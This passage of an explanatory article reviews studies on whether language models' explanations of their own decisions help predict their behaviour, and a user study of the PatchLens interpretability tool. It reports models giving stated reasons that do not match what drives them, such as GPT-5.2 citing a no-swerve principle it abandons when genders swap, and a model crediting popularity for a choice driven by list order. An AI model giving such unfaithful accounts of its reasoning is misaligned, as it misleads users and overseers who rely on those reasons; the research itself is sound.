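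Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving and killing four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. A reader who believed the stated principle would have confidently predicted the wrong action.

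A model's own explanation was better than one by a different model that had given the same answer, but only by 2 to 4 points on the scale of possible improvement. The other models' explanations still achieved 28% to 33%. As with the Wikipedia passages, most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

Mayne and colleagues' study had no human predictors, although in a summary on LessWrong, an online forum, they describe their measure as whether self-explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour.

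### Explanations of surprising behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations, then had an AI agent investigate the causes by editing the prompts.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). This function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". It was still wrong 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower". The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on what the names suggested instead of on the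 arithmetic. People can test each part of this behavioural explanation by changing the names.

The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the behaviour. They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, and tested whether the explanations helped five predictor models answer questions from new investigations. Neither Qwen model's explanations improved the predictors' answers.

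Next, they trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The training had taught the models to suggest specific causes and edits with confidence, but these were often wrong. The explanations still helped weak predictors because they had little else to base their predictions on, but confident mistakes could mislead strong predictors, which could already predict well from the conversation.

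No people took part, so the results don't show that experts should ignore these explanations and novices should read them. A novice might also rely on a wrong explanation more than a weak model does.

### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different, and this is probably the main reason. A description of a heart patient lists a few features, and the altered question changes at most two of them. A self-explanation can help just by naming the features that mattered. In the 50-line script with the randomNum function, the names of two inputs caused the error. An explanation that left out those names would not help predict the effect of changing them.

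The two studies also chose their cases differently. Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary decisions, while Karvonen and colleagues searched for behaviour that seemed strange. A model's explanation of its decision may resemble the one a sensible person would give. If so, it will work fairly well for predicting the model's behaviour when the model behaves sensibly and fail when it doesn't. One model that had to pick two shows from a list always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first, and in its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

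Other differences between the studies explain less of the difference in their results. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the most capable available, and stronger ones might have gained less from the explanations. But in the August study, the untrained models' explanations didn't help even the weak predictors. The choice of models to explain can't account for the whole difference either, since Qwen models gave useful explanations in the February study.

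The studies also had conflicting results on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In the February study, models' own explanations were slightly more useful than other models' explanations. In the August study, researchers trained one model to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour, and a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. These are different tests, because a model might explain its own answer slightly better than another model could without being any better at learning to predict itself.

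If the bank's applicants fill in a form with ten boxes, the language model's reasons may help someone predict its decision on a similar form. But applicants are most likely to ask for reasons when a decision seems strange, and the evidence for self-explanations is weakest in those cases.

### Showing people the inside of a language model

Researchers have also tried to explain language models through their internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read a model's activity and describe it in words or labelled features. None of the tools helped Claude predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. They usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

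Lincroft and colleagues tested a structural approach on people in November 2026. Their tool, PatchLens, shows a language model's internal state as a grid of words, with one row for each piece of the prompt and one column for each layer. Each cell contains the word closest to the model's state at that point. Users can drag a cell from one prompt to another. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but a user who drags in the right cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower can change the answer to "Paris".

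The study randomly assigned 61 people without a background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an established tool that shows how the parts of a small language model process text. Both tools show a model's internals, so the study compared two structural explanations and didn't test whether either is better than a behavioural one.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
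|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The knowledge result was inconclusive. Transformer Explainer users scored 1.22 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from 2.78 points in their favour to 0.34 points in favour of PatchLens users. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5 against 3.30), although they answered fewer questions correctly. They also reported significantly lower mental demand (p = 0.009), but still rated it 7 out of 10. Transformer Explainer users were more interested in learning about AI at the start.

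The knowledge questions covered how language models generate text, for example that they produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nobody had to predict what a model would write, so someone could get full marks without being able to predict how the bank's model would respond to a letter about a divorce.

The difference in prompts is the clearest result, though it is partly due to the tools' designs. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests prompts to try. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nearly all its users' prompts just extended that sentence.

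Some PatchLens users went beyond the tutorial's examples and ran small experiments on the model's behaviour. One lesson shows that a model can't recall a favourite colour from an earlier conversation, because its only input is the current prompt. One participant repeated this test with a favourite pet and then with their mother's name. This meant changing the input and observing the output, which didn't require seeing any of the model's layers.
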